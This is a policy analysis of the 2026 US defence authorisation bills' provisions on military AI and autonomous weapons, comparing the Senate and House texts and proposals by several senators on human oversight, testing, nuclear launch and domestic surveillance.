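The AI provisions in earlier defence laws mostly require the Pentagon to study and report. Besides setting up the steering committee, the fiscal 2026 law requires a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon uses and guidelines for buying new ones, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

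According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon's annual report to the defence committees on lethal autonomous weapons covers the weapons that senior officials have approved under Directive 3000.09, those they have excused from review, those still under review and those they did not approve. Members who read it should therefore learn whether the review has ever stopped a weapon, a long-debated question that outsiders cannot answer. The main report must be unclassified, so the committees could presumably release much of it.

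### Where the new language came from

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March, while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic over the same issues. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, the bill would let autonomous weapons kill only under "appropriate levels" of human judgement and supervision. It would also forbid the Pentagon to launch nuclear weapons with AI, or to spy with it on people in the United States without a legal reason. The secretary of defence could waive the limits on weapons in "extraordinary circumstances". In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, Slotkin said she expected the Senate committee to put her bill into its base text, its starting draft, and she took that as a sign of Republican agreement.

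Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (*S. 4656*, 2026) is stricter. "High-consequence" uses, including nuclear weapons, lethal targeting, domestic surveillance and cyber operations, would need approval from senior officials and a notice to Congress. The secretary could field a fully autonomous weapon only if both chambers passed a resolution approving it. Semi-autonomous systems could still defend against missiles and identify targets.

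Senator Mark Kelly worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, on the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Kelly introduced the bill on June 4, a day before Trump signed the memo, so he cannot have written it in response. He added his amendment to the defence bill a few days later. Small Wars Journal reports that the amendment codifies the Pentagon's 2023 policy.

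Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *HALO Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), also came out in June. It would cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". The Pentagon would have to make specific people accountable for each system.

According to Liang, the Senate committee based its main text on a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed and added substantial portions of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill. Coons and Reed introduced their bill three days after the memo, but they had almost certainly begun work on it earlier, since it runs to 22 pages and reworks much of Directive 3000.09.

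| Date in 2026 | Event | Before the memo? |
|---|---|---|
| March | Slotkin's bill | Yes |
| May 26 | House subcommittee drafts | Yes |
| June 2 | Gillibrand's bill | Yes |
| June 3 | Advocates' letter to both armed services committees | Yes |
| June 4 | Kelly's bill; House committee approves its NDAA | Yes |
| June 8 | Coons–Reed bill | No |
| June 10 | Senate committee finishes its NDAA | No |
| July 17 | House bill on human authority over autonomous weapons | No |

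### Lethal force in the Senate text

The main rules are in Section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's version of the NDAA. The section first sets a Pentagon policy "to maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", while providing "appropriate human oversight". The committee softened this standard from Coons and Reed's earlier wording, "continuous and rigorous human oversight".

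The secretary must ensure that the design and use of each weapon "enables commanders and operators to exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each target and is close to Horowitz's broad sense of a human in the loop. Another provision, Section 1653, is titled "Requirements for human oversight of use of force", but Liang thinks that, overall, the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons.

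Section 1647 lists features that each system should have. Operators should be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, take manual control if an enemy jams it, and understand its status and the logic of its decisions. The system should also record how it selected targets and what its operators did, which would help an investigator after a bad strike. But these duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and three of them, including supervision and the ability to stop the weapon, apply only "when appropriate given system design". A contractor could design a drone to fly without a radio link and then argue that supervision does not suit the design. The qualification ought to depend on the mission instead, so that contractors can't exempt themselves through their design choices.

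The Coons–Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), also fails to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a long-standing problem with the directive. It says that these consist of two levels, but then defines the levels by danger. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to people if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses moderate to high risk. That is a sensible way to sort weapons, and Emil Michael wants rules based on risk. Yet the bill puts Level 2 weapons through the same review as Level 1 weapons. The only extra requirement at Level 2 is a privacy assessment, which applies to AI software.

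Liang describes the committee's text as codifying the directive's review process. It does codify most of the questions reviewers must ask, but it changes the reviewers. It would reduce the directive's three approvals before formal development to one, from Michael "or a designee of the Secretary of Defense". Whoever approves would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs but would not need his approval, and the text leaves out the under secretary for policy.

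The word "designee" could matter even more, because Hegseth might name the head of his planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon could keep the directive's three approvals in addition to the statutory one, but the Senate text would not require it to. Members who want the law to preserve the present review would need to restore the other two officials.

The testing rules are better. The Pentagon's test office would have to ensure that each covered system works "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The Coons–Reed version applies regardless of a programme's purchasing route or whether it is on the office's oversight list. That would close a gap that now leaves most "middle tier" weapons outside the office's oversight. But the office may not have enough testers to do the work after Hegseth's cuts.

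The committee would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The memo's public text does not provide for one. Operators would have a way to report concerns about a weapon "without fear of reprisal", which should make the repository more complete.

### Exceptions and waivers

Several of the Coons–Reed bill's ten exceptions also appear in the directive, including those for mines, unarmed vehicles and munitions that an operator guides by hand. Two others cover supervised weapons that fire at equipment to defend against attack. The committee changed some of the bill's wording, so these details may differ in its version.

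The first of these is wider than the directive's equivalent because it covers weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" without limiting them to local defence. Michael's space-based missile interceptors would therefore be exempt from the review if an operator supervised them, which should satisfy him on that point.

A weapon exempt from senior review would also be exempt from the bill's testing requirement, which applies only to systems covered by the bill's general policy. The exceptions remove a weapon from that policy. The directive's testing rules would still apply, but the bill would leave Hegseth free to change them. This may be a drafting mistake, since defensive weapons can also fail seriously, for example if a missile interceptor fires at an airliner.

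The ninth exception, for "systems that are not weapon systems", is the most confusing. The bill requires senior review of every "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops or fields, which would include office chatbots and targeting software. Taken literally, the exception would exempt nearly all of these capabilities, including software like Maven that recommends targets from a headquarters. Without the exception, Michael would have to review hundreds of harmless tools. Congress could solve both problems by limiting the review to AI that helps decide whom or what to attack.

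The last exception is for weapons that no person continuously monitors. The secretary could exempt such a weapon after reviewing it, finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and notifying the defence committees. If any of those committees objected within 30 days, the exemption would fail. The committees' veto may not survive a court challenge. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress cancel an executive decision, and a veto by a single committee is even harder to defend. The administration would probably treat an objection as non-binding advice.

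Michael's office could also waive the updated legal review that a weapon needs before it is fielded, if the military is deploying the weapon in a real conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The waiver is supposed to be temporary, but the bill lets it last "for longer than one year" and sets no maximum.

### Nuclear launch and surveillance

The exceptions would not lift the bill's three prohibitions. One repeats the requirement for appropriate human judgement over lethal force. Another, in the committee's version quoted by Liang, bans the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This would make the policy statement Congress passed for fiscal 2025 enforceable. Unlike Gillibrand's bill, it would not cover AI that chooses nuclear targets. It also would not cover AI that warns the president of an attack. The ban is worth having, though few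 officials were proposing to let AI launch nuclear weapons.

The Coons–Reed bill would bar the secretary from using AI for "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" people reasonably believed to be in the United States without a warrant based on probable cause. The ban would apply "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems meant to cover records that agencies buy. It would also protect noncitizens in the country, whom EPIC was concerned about, but not Americans abroad.

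The clause ends with an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". The first part of the clause would appear to require a warrant if an agency searched purchased location records for protesters. But an agency that shares the Defense Intelligence Agency's view of purchased data could call the search lawful and rely on the exception. Trump's surveillance ban has the same weakness. Liang also finds the committee's text less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals.

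The military has legitimate reasons to monitor some people without a criminal warrant, such as suspected foreign spies under court orders, so members could keep the exception but name the statutes that an agency may rely on. An agency would then need a warrant to buy data from a broker unless Congress had authorised the purchase, and its own legal opinion would not be enough.

### The House order on planning and targets

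The House committee's draft would instead have the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 to also cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The draft's examples, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, are operational planning, developing targets, matching weapons to them, and recommending attacks. The language came from the subcommittee on cyber and information technologies, whose proposals were among the drafts that leaders released on May 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

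Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". He said the military used AI heavily to plan strikes in Iran, asking it to decide what to attack, which weapons to use and how to carry out the strikes. Many people with different expertise work on a conventional plan, and they can catch one another's errors. An AI system may consider the same factors, but its users can rarely see how it weighed them.

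The House text covers software that the Senate's exceptions might leave out, but it requires the Pentagon to write rules without specifying what they must contain. Liang calls the House text "sparer" and more deferential. Hegseth could comply with a page of general principles. Combining the House's scope with the Senate's testing and record-keeping duties would work better than either draft alone.

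The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* also includes sections on reporting AI incidents and deploying new models rapidly. It would authorise regional testing hubs and a central list of test facilities, including those run by universities and non-profits. That could give the Pentagon more places to test, but it would not make the people judging the results independent.

### What the advocates asked for

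On June 3, the day before the House committee met, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network wrote to the leaders of both armed services committees. The three advocacy groups asked Congress to require that a person decide whether to attack each target, and that this operator have the time and information needed to judge properly. They warned that the Pentagon could rewrite its directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Trump ordered an update to the directive two days later.

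The letter relied on a speech in which Vice President JD Vance told Air Force cadets that humans must make decisions over life and death, which made it harder for Republicans to dismiss the request as an attack on the administration. But neither committee's text is known to have met the request. The Senate's wording, "ultimate human responsibility," lets a commander be responsible for an attack without approving the target, which is what the groups wanted to prevent.

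*Hands on the Trigger*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation in April 2026, shows how such a rule might work. Congress would set a minimum time for an operator to consider each attack, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for defensive systems that have to react immediately. In some cases the minimum would be only a few seconds, which might stop an operator from clicking through a list without looking but is too short to discover that a supposed barracks is a school. Suppliers would also have to document a model's tests, training data and known failures before winning a contract.

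The bipartisan House bill that Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced in July comes closer to the letter, but not as close as its title suggests. The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) calls for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever the military uses an autonomous system to kill intentionally. The word "or" means oversight alone would be enough. Axios notes that missile defence would be exempt.

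For five years, commanders would also have to check each target against a source not generated entirely by AI. This is practical, but it would not necessarily have prevented the strike on the Iranian girls' school, because a commander could have complied by checking the same outdated database. The bill should also require the second source to be recent.

### Critics of the exceptions

Arms-control experts and academics objected mainly to the Slotkin and Gillibrand bills. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, told Responsible Statecraft that requiring "appropriate" judgement without defining the term creates a loophole likely to make Slotkin's bill meaningless. He also asked what Gillibrand's bill would achieve if an enthusiast for military AI such as Michael could approve the dangerous uses. His second objection applies even more strongly to the Senate committee's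 text, which gives Michael the lead in reviewing weapons.

John Ramming Chappell, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, accepted that waivers are normal in national security bills. But when a system could kill civilians with little human involvement, he would rather require Congress to approve it than let the president waive the rules and report afterwards. An ordinary waiver lets the weapon go ahead unless Congress can pass a law to stop it, probably over a veto, while Gillibrand's rule blocks it until Congress approves.

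Klare was more favourable, calling the exceptions in both bills "very strict" because senior officials would have to explain them credibly. He conceded that a determined Pentagon would always find a way around Congress. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute thought the bills were flawed but worth proposing because members could improve them. That is the most useful way to view a first draft, but the committee later weakened at least one standard, changing "continuous and rigorous" oversight to "appropriate".

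### The case against fixed rules

Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight". But he worries that controls suited to today's models may hold back better ones later, and he expects it to be hard to loosen them in time. Rounds has similarly remarked that AI policy can go out of date in six months.

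The fate of this year's NDAA supports Bender. If Congress puts a technical limit in the annual defence bill, it usually can't correct it until the following year's bill, which an unrelated dispute can delay. A secretary of defence, by contrast, can revise a directive in weeks. An enemy who learned that American law required, say, a ten-second wait before every attack could design weapons to exploit the delay.

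The argument is strongest against technical limits of that kind, but the Senate text has few of them. It mostly requires tests, reviews and records, and lets the Pentagon choose the methods. In the Coons–Reed version, an approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant", so most routine software updates could presumably go ahead without another senior review. Congress could give stricter rules an expiry date, as the July House bill does for its target checks. Those rules would then lapse unless Congress renewed them.

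### A bill stalled over Iran and voting rules

The House committee approved its NDAA by 44 votes to 12, after 14 hours and about 900 amendments, Roll Call reported. All twelve opponents were Democrats, according to MeriTalk. The committee vote was bipartisan, but on July 14 Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's version. The vote to proceed was 50–46, short of the 60 needed. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, cited objections to Trump's war with Iran.

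The full House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that most Democrats voted against it because of the war. House Republicans arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would impose stricter identification rules on voters, to the bill. Trump had said he would not sign other legislation until that act reached him, but Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes for it. Mike Rogers, the House committee's Republican chairman, called the House vote "a single step in a long process" (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026).

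The main obstacles were unrelated to AI. Senate Democrats were blocking a bill that contained their own colleagues' rules on autonomous weapons, presumably because they thought the war mattered more or expected to restore the rules in a final deal.

Normally each chamber passes its own bill before negotiators combine them, but leaders can agree on a text informally and bring it straight to both floors, as they did for fiscal 2025. MyMilitaryBenefits' *House Passes 2027 NDAA, Senate Next* (2026) reported in August that informal talks had begun and that some observers expected a final vote in late autumn or after the election. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarises a spending bill dated November and still refers to S. 4784 as the authorisation act.

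It is unclear whether the White House objects to any of the AI provisions, whether negotiators had settled them by early December, or which ones had been cut. Trump has some reason to want a bill, because the Senate version would rename the Defense Department the Department of War. If Congress does not finish the bill before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, both versions lapse.

### What a Democratic majority can do

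Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. As ranking members, Reed in the Senate and Adam Smith in the House would normally then become chairs of the armed services committees. They could decide which hearings to hold and, subject to their committees' rules, issue subpoenas. They could also help Warren and Gallego pursue questions that Hegseth was free to ignore in the summer.

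Several documents would be worth demanding:

- the revised Directive 3000.09, or an explanation of why it is late;
- the governance policy and classified annex;
- every waiver that keeps a supplier despite the termination clause;
- the contracts with the eight AI companies, including any later changes.

Congress may find it easier to get the contracts from the companies than from Hegseth. He could resist a subpoena by claiming that the president is entitled to confidential advice, and if Congress held him in contempt, the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. A civil suit to enforce the subpoena could take years. A company would have a weaker excuse for withholding a signed contract, though under Trump's November 20 order, the White House would hear about the request at once.

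The committees can also apply pressure by withholding money. Section 1629 of the Senate committee's NDAA would hold back 15% of the funds for one AI programme until the Pentagon's AI office briefs both armed services committees. A Democratic Congress could do the same with the budget for autonomous weapons until Hegseth produced his new directive. Such conditions would be harder for him to ignore than a letter, because he would lose part of the funding for a programme he wants.

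New laws are harder to pass, because Democrats would need many Republican votes to override a veto and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The NDAA is therefore still the best opportunity to pass one. Congress can refuse money more easily than it can restrict its use, because it can leave a programme out of the spending bill. Trump could veto that bill too, but he would risk a shutdown.

Democratic control would not guarantee tighter limits either. Coons and Reed wrote the policy of maximising autonomy into their bill, and their main safeguard is a review by a Trump appointee. If Reed leads drafting of the next NDAA, he may well restore the stronger wording on oversight, but he has not proposed that a person approve every target. Gillibrand and the signers of the June letter would still have to persuade him to require that.

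The latest known drafts meet the CFR fellows' requests only in part:

| Request | Senate committee text | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen: put the revised weapons rules into law | Contains its own version of the 2023 review, with fewer officials; the revised rules are not public | Orders the Pentagon to revise the directive and extend it to planning and targeting |
| Nguyen: put assurance and accountability into law | Requires tests, targeting records and a repository of failures | Provides for AI incident reporting |
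| Nguyen: ban unlawful domestic surveillance | Based on a bill that bans it but excepts activity the law allows | No ban reported |
| Nguyen: fund talent, computing power and independent evaluation | Has sections on computing and data centres; gives testing to the Pentagon's own test office | Authorises regional test hubs, but not independent evaluators as far as is known |
| Horowitz: pay close attention to national security uses of AI | Has 15 consecutive sections on AI and data | Covers AI used in planning and targeting |
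| Horowitz: enshrine "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force | Requires "ultimate human responsibility", but Section 1647 does not require approval of each target | Leaves the standard to the Pentagon |
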